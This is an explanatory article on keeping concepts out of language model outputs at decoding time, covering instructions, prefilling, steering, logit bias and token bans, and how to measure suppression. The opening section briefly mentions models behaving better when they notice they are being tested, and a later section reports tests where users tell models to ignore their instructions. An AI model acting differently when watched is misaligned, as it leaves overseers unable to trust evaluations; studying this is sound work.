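# Suppressing concepts in language model outputs at decoding time: methods and costs

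## How a model chooses its next word, and where the choice can be changed

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a reply in small pieces. At each step, the model computes a score for every piece it could write next, sampling software picks one, and the process repeats with that piece added to the text. This conversion of scores into text is called decoding. Suppressing a concept at decoding time means keeping a subject, a phrase or a habit of speech out of the reply by intervening while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

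The most common reason to do this is that models overuse certain names and phrases. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared word frequencies in 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, with those in human text. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often in the model's writing. That ratio is so large partly because human writers rarely use the name, but stock phrases also appeared hundreds of times as often as in human text.

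Developers sometimes want a model to avoid a topic. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A company might also want its assistant never to name an unreleased product.

Researchers also suppress a concept to find out how it affects a model's behavior. Models sometimes generate remarks that a prompt looks like a test, and this evaluation awareness may make them behave better than they otherwise would. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed two models' internal states away from the concept of being tested. The models' self-preservation scores did not rise, so the researchers found no sign that evaluation awareness had distorted their measurements. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness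 and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) applies the same reasoning to refusals.

Retraining the model is often not an option, because there is no time or the person with the problem does not have the weights. According to *The Goblin Incident* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, OpenAI found out why its models were mentioning goblins only after training of GPT-5.5 had begun. The company therefore added a sentence, which appeared twice, to the standing instructions of Codex, its coding agent, forbidding talk of creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data.

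Retraining can also lower writing quality, depending on the method. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma to avoid phrases it overused. When they used Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse text, writing quality fell by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. A method they designed themselves removed more of the phrases and kept quality within 1% of the original. Unlike retraining, an intervention at decoding time can be applied to one request and left out of the next, which suits a researcher who wants to compare the same model with and without a concept.

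### From text to a score for every token

Models read text as tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word, as OpenAI's *Advanced usage* explains. A leading space counts as part of the token, so "time" and " time" are different tokens, each with its own ID number. OpenAI's help article on logit bias gives those numbers as 2435 and 640, but they apply to only one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). A user's post, *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, points out that the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assigns 1712 and 892 to the same two tokens. Less common words may split into several tokens, as "catatonic" does into "cat" and "atonic".

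The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the current token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations. They contain much of the information the model has computed about the text so far, including its topic, and some layers contain more of this than others. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) intervenes about 85% of the way up a small Gemma model because the activations there are richer in meaning.

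From the top layer's activations the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number the user sets. At T = 1 the formula is plain softmax.

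Suppose a user asks a model to describe a beach without mentioning the sea, and the reply so far is "The sand sloped gently down to the". The table shows the possible next tokens, with invented logits and a vocabulary of only four tokens to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | T = 1, with " sea" banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sea" | 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0 |
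| " water" | 3.2 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| " rocks" | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| " road" | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

### Drawing the token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it would write "sea" every time. Most systems instead draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and gives unlikely tokens a better chance, as the fourth column shows, while a temperature below 1 sharpens them.

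A real vocabulary has a very long tail of tokens that make no sense in context, and random drawing will eventually pick one. Filters remove this tail before the draw. Min-p, the most important filter for what follows, discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's probability, then rescales the rest to add up to one. With the fraction at 0.1, the cut-off in the third column is 0.063, so min-p keeps "rocks" and discards "road".

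*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and illustrated its purpose with a sentence about a rainbow resulting from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something the model had to name. At temperature 1, the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, that fell to 34.4%, and words such as "moisture" became more likely. Min-p cut the candidates back to "light" and "sunlight".

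*Min-k Sampling* (2026) argues that min-p still lets poor tokens through when the temperature is raised. In the beach example, the cut-off falls to 0.046 at T = 2, and "road" can be drawn again. Results from Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that min-p's protection is limited at high temperatures. On grade-school math problems at temperature 1.5, the model Mistral 7B answered 18.4% correctly with min-p and 0.7% with top-p, an older filter that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total. At temperature 3, it answered none correctly with either filter.

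A single number, the output entropy, describes how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. If one token has all the probability, H is zero. The beach example gives 0.91 nats at T = 1 and 1.21 at T = 2, and four equally likely tokens would give ln 4, or 1.39. Entropy is useful here because an intervention can change how spread out the probabilities are at each step while leaving the text looking normal.

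Once the software has drawn a token, it adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If "sea" appears in the first sentence despite the suppression, it becomes part of the input for every later step and makes "waves" and "tide" more likely.

### Four places to intervene

The beach request passes four points at which someone could keep the sea out.

The first place to change the choice is the prompt. An instruction such as "Do not mention the sea" enters the model as tokens like any others and influences the reply only through the layers, so nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. The instruction also puts the word "sea" in the model's input. Paech and colleagues say that such instructions have limited effect and may even backfire, though they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves.

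Candussio and colleagues measured how often models obey a ban on certain words, using an Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using a set of forbidden words. Gemma-3-4B followed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when it had not seen the forbidden words and in 91.2% when the prompt listed them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, given the list, followed them in 72.2%, or 97.4% when it could reason before answering. Instructions therefore work fairly well for a handful of forbidden words and a description of at most 30 words. It is less clear whether they would work for the lists of Paech and colleagues, which run to thousands of phrases. Giving an instruction requires only the ability to send the model text.

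The next place to intervene is the opening of the reply. In prefilling, the user writes the first words of the reply, perhaps "Behind the dunes, the sand is", and the model continues from there. This works because the loop treats inserted tokens the same way as tokens the model drew. Prefilling requires control of the reply, which anyone running an open model has but a company selling access to a closed model can withhold. Anthropic once promoted the technique in a guide called *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, but its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that a prefilled request to these models returns an error, and recommends using the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, instead.

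A third option is steering, which changes the activations while the layers are computing them. A small piece of code attached to a layer (a hook) adds or removes a direction associated with the sea each time the layer produces its output. A later section explains how people find such directions. Because the change happens before the model computes any logits, the scores of "sea", "tide" and "surf" should all fall together if the direction does represent the sea, and nobody has to list the words. Steering is possible only with open weights or from inside the company that holds the weights.

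The last place to change the choice is the logits, the scores the model computes for each token. Code can lower any token's score before the next token is drawn. A hard ban sets the score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. Backtracking also intervenes at the logits, but only after a whole forbidden phrase has appeared. It then returns to where the phrase began and chooses again.

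Someone running the model on their own machine can see and change every logit, while users of a commercial service are limited to what its interface offers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents logit_bias, a parameter that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. According to the same page, parameter support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. A 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation lists logit_bias, temperature and returned log probabilities as unsupported on the reasoning models Microsoft hosted. In a user forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one poster reports that GPT-5.1 still returned some log probabilities while other models in the GPT-5 series returned an error. A test request can show whether a model accepts these parameters before anything is built on them.

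Closed models seem to be moving toward fewer controls. In its guide, Anthropic also tells developers to leave out temperature and the filter settings top_p and top_k. A user of Claude Fable 5.2 therefore has few ways to suppress a concept other than instructing the model to avoid it.

### A word is not a concept

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of bans. Banning " sea" spreads its probability over the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, which makes "water" the most likely token at 0.76. Even with "water", "ocean", "waves" and "surf" also banned, the model could still describe salt on the wind and boats at anchor, and any reader would know that the sand ended at the sea. Software can find and block a word because it is a string of characters, but the concept includes any wording that a reader would recognize as the sea.

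OpenAI's help article unintentionally shows that banning a token can leave the concept in place. In its example, a cook who owns no pot bans the token for "pot" from a recipe, which may then call for a "saucepan". The article presents this as a success, but a saucepan is a pot, so the cook may be no better off.

The game Taboo relies on the same weakness, since a player wins by conveying an idea without its usual words. Candussio and colleagues blocked the forbidden words and others with the same stems during generation, then had a second run of Gemma guess the target from each description. The target was among its ten most likely answers 17.0% of the time, compared with 11.3% for descriptions written with only an instruction to avoid the words. Both rates are low, but the strict ban did not make the idea harder to recognize and may have made it easier. The researchers suggest that the ban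 pushed the model toward more precise paraphrases.

A model can also keep a habit after the words that usually signal it are blocked. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before they check a step. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a list of such words in two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The models could still check and revise their work in plainer sentences, which a count of the word "wait" would have missed. The larger model's accuracy changed only slightly, rising from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and falling from 91.2% to 89.5% on grade-school math.

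Bans also block words they were not meant to block. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on its first token blocks every other word that starts with that token, including "cat". Banning a whole word can cause the same problem, because one spelling can have several meanings. A ban on "waves", added to keep the sea out of the beach description, also blocks the verb in "a woman waves from the dunes".

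## Defining the concept and measuring its suppression

Before suppressing a concept, a tester has to decide what counts as the concept appearing. For the beach description, the tester could forbid the word "sea", every word formed from "sea" or "ocean", or any passage that would lead a reader to conclude that the beach is by the sea. Each of these bans needs its own detector, a procedure that marks a finished reply as containing the concept or free of it.

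### Three levels of a ban

The narrowest ban covers exact words. The tester lists words such as "sea", "ocean", "wave", "tide" and "surf", and software searches each reply for them. The search needs a rule for where a word starts and ends, because a bare search for "sea" also finds "season" and "disease". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) ignored capitalization and counted a match only if no letter or digit came directly before or after it, so "Paris" counted and "Parisian" did not. Whole-word matching is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but it misses plurals, derived words, misspellings and paraphrases.

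The next level adds inflected and derived forms, such as "seas" and "oceanic". The software reduces each word to a stem or lemma before comparing it with the list. A stemmer cuts off endings, which turns "oceanic" into "ocean". A lemmatizer finds the dictionary form, which links "swam" to "swim". The two methods miss different words, so it makes sense to use both, as Candussio and colleagues did when they scored their Taboo descriptions. Neither will reliably connect "seaside" with "sea", so the tester has to add such words by hand.

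Matching stems also flags harmless text, including the sentence about the woman who waves from the dunes. Banning a phrase causes more trouble if the software stems each word separately. One Taboo card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". The researchers' stem-based ban therefore treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden words and blocked 2,171 tokens.

The widest ban covers any expression of the concept, whatever the wording. Researchers who suppress evaluation awareness need this ban because a model can remark that a situation looks staged without using the word "test". One detector is a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply and a definition of the concept, then decides whether the reply expresses it. The definition has to settle borderline cases, such as whether "salt on the wind" counts as a mention of the sea, and the tester should write it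 before seeing any results. If two people who apply the definition to the same replies often disagree, a judge model is unlikely to do better. Judge models also miss hints and flag replies that don't express the concept.

The other detector is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into one vector, and the score measures how closely the reply's vector matches the concept's in direction. This takes little compute, but the score has no natural cut-off. A reply about a harbor may score high without mentioning the sea, and one sentence about the sea in a long reply may barely change the score.

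### What to record

The tester runs the same prompts with and without the intervention, keeps the temperature and filter settings fixed, and takes eight measurements.

| Measurement | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Suppression rate | Rate without the intervention minus rate with it, divided by the rate without it; one figure per detector |
| Indirect leakage | Among replies that pass the string match, the share in which a judge or reader still finds the concept |
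| Over-suppression | Share of prompts that properly ask for the concept and get no proper answer; share of harmless uses of a listed word that disappear |
| Text quality | Ratings of fluency and of how well the reply does what the prompt asked |
| Lexical diversity | Different words divided by total words, in passages of equal length |
| Refusals | Share of replies that decline the request |
| Output entropy | Mean entropy per token, in nats |
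| Speed | Tokens per second, and seconds per finished reply |

The suppression rate is misleading by itself because an empty reply also avoids the concept. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore had a judge score each reply from 0 to 2 on absence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. They combined the scores using the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which a single low score pulls down sharply. A reply that scores 2 for absence of the concept and fluency but 0.5 for following the instruction gets 1.0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.5. The three separate scores are still worth reporting because the combined score does not show which of them was low.

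A test for over-suppression needs prompts such as "What causes the tides?", which nobody can answer well without mentioning the sea. Paech and colleagues included a test of this kind, with prompts that demand a banned phrase. A company that never wants the subject raised may accept failure on this test, but the tester should decide beforehand whether failure is acceptable.

The guessing test from the Taboo study can also measure indirect leakage, though models guess poorly. Candussio and colleagues found that when people had time to write careful Taboo descriptions, other people guessed the target from 85% of them. Gemma's ten most likely answers included the target for 25% of these descriptions, and gpt-oss-20b's for 2.5%. A model's failure to guess the concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

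### Why an instruction must be a baseline

The test needs two baselines. The first is the unmodified model, used to measure how often the concept appears without suppression. The second is the same model with a sentence such as "Do not mention the sea" in its prompt. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort or computation, so a more complicated method is worth using only if it works better.

Wu and colleagues compared an instruction with steering vectors in six tests on four Gemma models, and the instruction had the higher combined score in all six. On the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, the instruction scored 1.26 and the best steering vector scored 1.03. The order reversed in a test with 20 rule-like concepts in which users told the model to ignore its instructions. On the same model, the instruction scored 0.28 when placed before the user's request, and the best steering vector scored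 0.73. A tester who expects hostile users should include prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions.

An instruction also works better for some words than for others. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model gave 16 answers to each prompt. It used the forbidden word in 5% of answers where its probability without the instruction, P₀, was below 0.2, and in 44% where P₀ was at least 0.8. The fitted curve was

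P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary prose, because a one-word answer leaves little room for paraphrase. But they show why the tester has to run the instruction on the same prompts as the other methods instead of reusing a success rate measured on another concept.

Rana also found evidence that instructions can backfire. Naming the forbidden word raised its probability in 27% of the prompts where the instruction failed and in 13% of those where it succeeded. Describing what the model should avoid instead of naming it may help, though Rana did not test this.

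### The White Bear study

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for traces of a concept in replies where an instruction had stopped the model from naming it. The title refers to a psychological finding that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent.

The researchers used 17 concepts and 136 short prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and ran each prompt in five versions. One version was the prompt alone. The other four added a request to include the concept, a ban on the concept by name, a ban on it by description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the replies with greedy decoding. The researchers then counted explicit mentions of the concept and measured how close each reply was to it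 in meaning.

| Added to the prompt | Replies counted | Named the concept | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 408 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Request to include the concept | 408 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Ban naming the concept | 375 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Ban describing the concept | 380 | 0% | 0.282 |
| Ban on something unrelated | 408 | 12.3% | 0.299 |

Explicit mentions fell from 48.3% to zero, but the 48.3% comes from prompts that asked for the concept. The right baseline is the 10.0% rate for prompts with nothing added. The zero is also doubtful, because the researchers' analysis of the suppression conditions excluded replies that named the concept. The direct ban has 33 fewer replies than the unmodified prompts. If all 33 named the concept, the true rate would be about 8%, only slightly below the baseline. The paper does not account for each missing reply, so the zero can't be treated as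 a success rate.

The shift in meaning is small. In matched pairs, replies under the direct ban were 0.012 more similar to the concept than replies with nothing added (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was 0.23. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 59% of the replies moved toward the concept and 41% moved away. The indirect ban also raised similarity by 0.012, with a d of 0.19. Asking for the concept raised it by 0.120, ten times as much.

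An average shift this small is not enough to determine whether any particular reply leaks the concept, and the study did not ask readers whether they noticed it. Some concepts may leak more than others. The shift was larger than average for "knife", "password" and "self-harm", and replies under a ban on "self-harm" often turned to crisis management and safety planning.

It is also unclear whether naming the concept in the ban caused the shift. Perhaps any prohibition changes the text a little. In matched pairs, replies under the unrelated ban were closer to the concept than replies under the direct ban by about 0.012. This comparison is imperfect because the unrelated-ban replies still include those that named the concept, which probably raises their average. The replies with nothing added have the same problem, so the true shift from that baseline could be larger than 0.012.

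The study also tested whether the concept could be recovered from the model's activations. For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a score between 0 and 1. The training data were sentences that contained the concept and matched sentences that did not. With activations averaged over all tokens, the probes separated new examples with an AUC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At layer 1, the average score was 0.16 with nothing added, 0.79 under the direct ban and 0.76 when the prompt asked for the concept. Under the indirect ban, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B also had raised scores.

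Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that suppressed concepts often persist inside the model. The wording of the prompt explains much of this result more simply, because the prompt names or describes the concept and the averaged activations appear to include the prompt. When the researchers used only the tokens associated with the concept, the gap between the ban and the unmodified prompt was already 0.58 at layer 0, where the activations hold little more than the identity of each token. With only the last token, the gap peaked at 0.28 in layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. It also covers only instructions, whereas a token ban does not require the concept to appear in the prompt.

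### A worked test sheet

Suppose a tester writes 200 prompts that are likely to elicit mentions of the sea without asking for them, such as requests to describe a beach or a fishing village. The tester compares the model's outputs under three conditions: unmodified, instructed not to mention the sea, and with a hard ban on a list of sea words. All the counts here are invented.

| Replies out of 200 that contain the sea, by detector | Unmodified | Instruction | Hard ban |
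|---|---|---|---|
| String match | 124 | 22 | 0 |
| Stem or lemma match | 130 | 26 | 8 |
| Judge model | 150 | 60 | 96 |

The suppression rate measured by the string match is 100% for the hard ban and 82% for the instruction. Measured by the judge, it is 36% for the ban and 60% for the instruction. The string match uses the same list as the ban, so the 100% rate confirms only that the ban works as programmed. The 96 replies that the judge flagged under the ban would contain gulls, salt air and boats at anchor.

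These rates need confidence intervals. The usual formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when the count is 0, as if 200 prompts had proved that the word can never appear. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula usually understates uncertainty in small tests, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

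[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 0 replies out of 200 it runs from 0% to 1.9%. For the judge's 96 it runs from 41% to 55%, and for the instruction's 60 from 24% to 37%. A sheet of this size can separate these two methods, but it could not separate 48% from 43%. Drawing ten replies per prompt would not turn 200 prompts into 2,000 independent results, because replies to the same prompt resemble one another. Rana handled this by resampling whole prompts when computing intervals.

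The judge's own errors are a further source of uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with two numbers: sensitivity, the share of replies containing the concept that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of clean replies that it passes. The corrected rate is

(judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

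Suppose people label 100 replies as containing the sea and 100 as not containing it, and the judge gets 90 and 85 of them right. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the rate under the hard ban from 48% to 44% and raises the unmodified rate from 75% to 80%, so the ban's suppression rate becomes 45%. The method of Lee and colleagues gives an interval of 32% to 55% for the 44%, which is wider than before because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates.

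This correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate with and without the intervention. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that judges graded one model's answers to biology questions much more accurately than another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A word ban can cause the same problem because it replaces plain mentions of the sea with hints that a judge may miss. If the judge detects only 70% of the sea passages in replies written under the ban, the corrected rate is 60% and the ban's suppression rate falls to 25%. The tester therefore needs hand-labeled replies from each condition.

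## Banning or discouraging tokens with logit bias

A negative logit bias makes a token less likely at every step of the reply, and a bias of minus infinity bans it completely. The method needs only a list of token IDs with a number for each, and it adds almost no computation to generation. How well it works depends on how probable the token was before the bias and on whether the list covers every way the model can write the word.

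### What a bias does to the probabilities

Suppose token i has probability pᵢ and the software adds b to its logit. In the softmax formula at temperature 1, the token's term exp(zᵢ) becomes exp(zᵢ + b), which is the old term multiplied by eᵇ. Every other term stays the same. Dividing all the terms by the old sum gives the token's new probability:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ eᵇ / (1 − pᵢ + pᵢ eᵇ)

Any other token j ends up with probability pⱼ / (1 − pᵢ + pᵢ eᵇ). The divisor is the same for all of them, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change. The table applies the formula to four tokens, with the bias on the first.

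| Token | No bias | b = −2 | b = −5 | Hard ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A bias of −2 divides a token's odds by e², about 7.4, whatever the odds were, but the effect on its probability depends on the starting value. A token at 0.05 falls to 0.007, while a token at 0.999 falls only to 0.993. A bias that sharply reduces the probability of an unlikely token can therefore have almost no effect on a token whose probability is close to 1.

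A mild bias is least likely to remove a word where the model is most confident in it, which is a problem for suppressing a concept. A model is likely to be most confident in "sea" in sentences that are about the sea, such as one that begins "The ship left the harbor and headed out to". A mild bias therefore removes most of the passing mentions but leaves many of the central ones.

Turning the formula around gives the bias needed to bring a token from probability p down to a target q:

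b = ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

Lowering a token's probability to 0.01 takes a bias of −1.7 if the token starts at 0.05, −6.8 if it starts at 0.90, and −11.5 if it starts at 0.999. A bias chosen by testing a few prompts is therefore right only for those prompts.

Small probabilities also add up over a long reply. If a reply has 50 places where "sea" has a probability of 0.05, and each draw is independent, the word appears at least once in 92% of replies. A bias of −2 cuts the probability at each place by a factor of seven, but the word still appears in 30% of replies.

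Other sampling settings also change the effect of a bias. If the software adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, a bias of −5 at temperature 2 has the effect of −2.5. Under greedy decoding, a bias has no effect until it lowers the token's score below that of the next-highest-scoring token, which happens at about −2.9 in the table. Any stronger negative bias then has the same effect as a hard ban.

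If the min-p filter runs after a hard ban, it can let through tokens that it would otherwise have removed as too unlikely. With the fraction at 0.1, the cut-off in the "No bias" column is 0.09, so only the first token passes. After a hard ban, the top probability is 0.50 and the cut-off falls to 0.05, so all three remaining tokens pass. They may be good synonyms, but the filter tests only their probability.

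A positive bias follows the same formula. OpenAI's help article describes using one to make the word "microwave" appear in text for a recipe site. A bias of 1 often had no effect, 5 worked, and 10 made the word appear too often. If the word's initial probability is 1%, these biases raise it to 2.7%, 60% and 99.6%, so the useful range is narrow.

### Building the token list

The list of tokens to suppress starts with every written form of the word. For "sea", these include "Sea", "SEA", "seas" and compounds such as "seaside", each with and without a leading space. The tokenizer for the exact model in use then converts these forms to token IDs.

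A ban can easily miss some forms of a word. In OpenAI's article, the ban on "time" covers both spacings, but the ban on "pot" covers only ID 1787. The model can still write "pots", or "pot" with the other spacing, if those forms have their own tokens.

With an open model, a short script can print every token in the vocabulary that contains the letters "sea". This catches forms nobody thought of, but it also returns tokens such as "search", "season" and "seal", so a person has to check the results.

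A word can still appear after the tokens for all its forms are banned, because vocabularies also contain short fragments and usually single letters. A model that cannot use the token for "sea" could in principle write "s" and then "ea". Models rarely do this without a ban, because their training text nearly always contained the standard split, but a ban makes it more likely by raising the probability of every other token. A check on whether a ban has worked should therefore search the finished text for the word, since a search for the banned token IDs would miss these alternative splits.

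The static ban in Candussio and colleagues' Taboo study closes this gap by blocking every token that is a prefix of a forbidden stem and every token that starts with a forbidden stem. For "miseria", this blocks the fragments the model could use to assemble the word, but it presumably also blocks "mi", the Italian for "me".

The average card blocked 469 of Gemma's 262,145 tokens, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The card with the phrase "per la miseria" blocked the most, at 2,171 tokens, including one for "larghezza" ("width") and one for the English word "permitting". The count understates the damage, because the blocked words "per" and "la" are among the most common in Italian, and losing them would hamper a writer far more than losing 2,000 rare words. A better list would have treated the phrase as a unit or dropped its function words.

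The broad ban did enforce the rules well. With it, 98.5% of Gemma's descriptions complied, against 91.2% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. The results for gpt-oss-20b were mixed:

| Share of descriptions | Instruction | Static ban |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning: followed the rules | 72.2% | 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning: used the target word | 3.1% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning: followed the rules | 97.4% | 92.3% |
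| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning: used the target word | 2.1% | 7.7% |

Using the target word breaks the rules of the game, but the target was never on the list of banned words. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target in 12.9% of descriptions when it faced no restriction, and the ban raised this rate slightly. The instruction lowered the rate even though it did not mention the target, possibly because a model can infer from an instruction what game it is playing, while a ban only removes some of its words.

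A word list can also fail when the output switches to another language. For example, a ban on English words for the sea does not block "mer" or "Meer". When Candussio and colleagues blocked words during generation, with either the static list or a version that backtracks, 6.35% of the human-judged descriptions switched to another language. Descriptions written under the instruction stayed in Italian.

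People also guessed the target more often from descriptions written under these bans (38.1%) than from those written under the instruction (23.4%). The samples were small, with eight annotators in all, but the result agrees with the model guesses in the same study.

### Banning a phrase or a word of several tokens

A static bias applies to single tokens, so it cannot directly target a phrase of several tokens. The simplest workaround is to ban the phrase's first token. Any service that accepts a logit bias can do this, because the ban does not depend on the preceding text. However, banning the first token of "catatonic" also removes "cat", and banning the first token of "a testament to" removes "a", which is hard to avoid in English.

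The alternative is to ban the last token of a phrase only when the text already ends with the rest of the phrase. Yu and colleagues used this method in their study of reasoning models. At each step, their code checks whether the text ends with all but the last token of any banned sequence. If it does, the code sets the logit of that last token to minus infinity for that step. In their example, "Alternatively" consists of tokens 201, 305 and 412, so the model cannot write 412 immediately after 201 and 305 but can write it anywhere else.

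Banning only the completing token leaves "cat" available and blocks "atonic" only after "cat". But the ban takes effect partway through the word, where the banned token tends to be most probable and the alternatives are worst. After "The patient sat motionless, almost cat", the model might give "atonic" a probability of 0.98. Banning it multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens by fifty, and the sampler has to choose among continuations that were very unlikely before the ban. The result could be "catlike", which is readable but wrong, or a nonsense word.

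Banning a phrase made of whole words harms the output less, because the model can usually find another way to continue. However, most of the phrase stays. If the ban covers "a rich tapestry of", the reply may still contain "a rich tapestry", which doesn't help a reader who dislikes the metaphor.

The completing-token method also requires code that can see the text and change the logits at each step, but the bias map in a commercial request stays fixed for the whole reply. A user could ban the last piece, "atonic", in that map, but this would also block "platonic" and "diatonic" if the tokenizer builds them from the same piece. Backtracking also removes the half-written phrase, but requires generating some text twice.

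### Blocking "wait" and "hmm" in reasoning models

Yu and colleagues compared a token ban with an instruction on tasks that have right answers. They banned the capitalized and lowercase forms of 31 words that often open a sentence in which a model reconsiders its work. The list included "wait", "hmm" and "oops", but also ordinary words such as "I", "we", "let", "using" and "like". The instruction told the models to use formal, objective language and listed the same words.

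The researchers tested two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), on four sets of problems: difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), questions on academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), a high-school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), and grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct, averaged over five runs.

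| Model and problem set | Unmodified | Instruction | Token ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

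For the larger model, the ban did better than the instruction on all four sets, and better than no intervention on three. For the smaller model, the instruction did better on three. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more ways to rephrase and so loses less when some words are banned. This is plausible, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule about size. The AIME results deserve little weight because the set has only 30 problems, so a difference of five percentage points is one and a half problems.

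Banning even a few dozen ordinary words can make a model less accurate. In one of the study's control conditions, blocking 35 arbitrary words such as "near", "first", "value" and "result" lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 78.6% to 74.6% for the smaller model and from 91.2% to 88.8% for the larger. Both models also lost a little over two points on BIG-Bench Hard, but neither lost any on MMLU-Pro. Blocking the reflection words lowered GSM8K accuracy by less than blocking the arbitrary words did, so much of the drop from blocking reflection words may come from losing common words of any kind.

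Under the token ban, the models still checked their work, using different words. In one GSM8K reply, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer. A judge model classified almost all of the larger model's reflective answers on GSM8K as still reflective under the ban.

The instruction had nearly the opposite effect. With it, many of the same model's GSM8K answers no longer contained any reflection, but on MMLU-Pro some of the most frequent listed words, including "wait", became more common than in the unmodified model. The instruction was therefore the better way to stop the checking on GSM8K, but removing the words required the ban.

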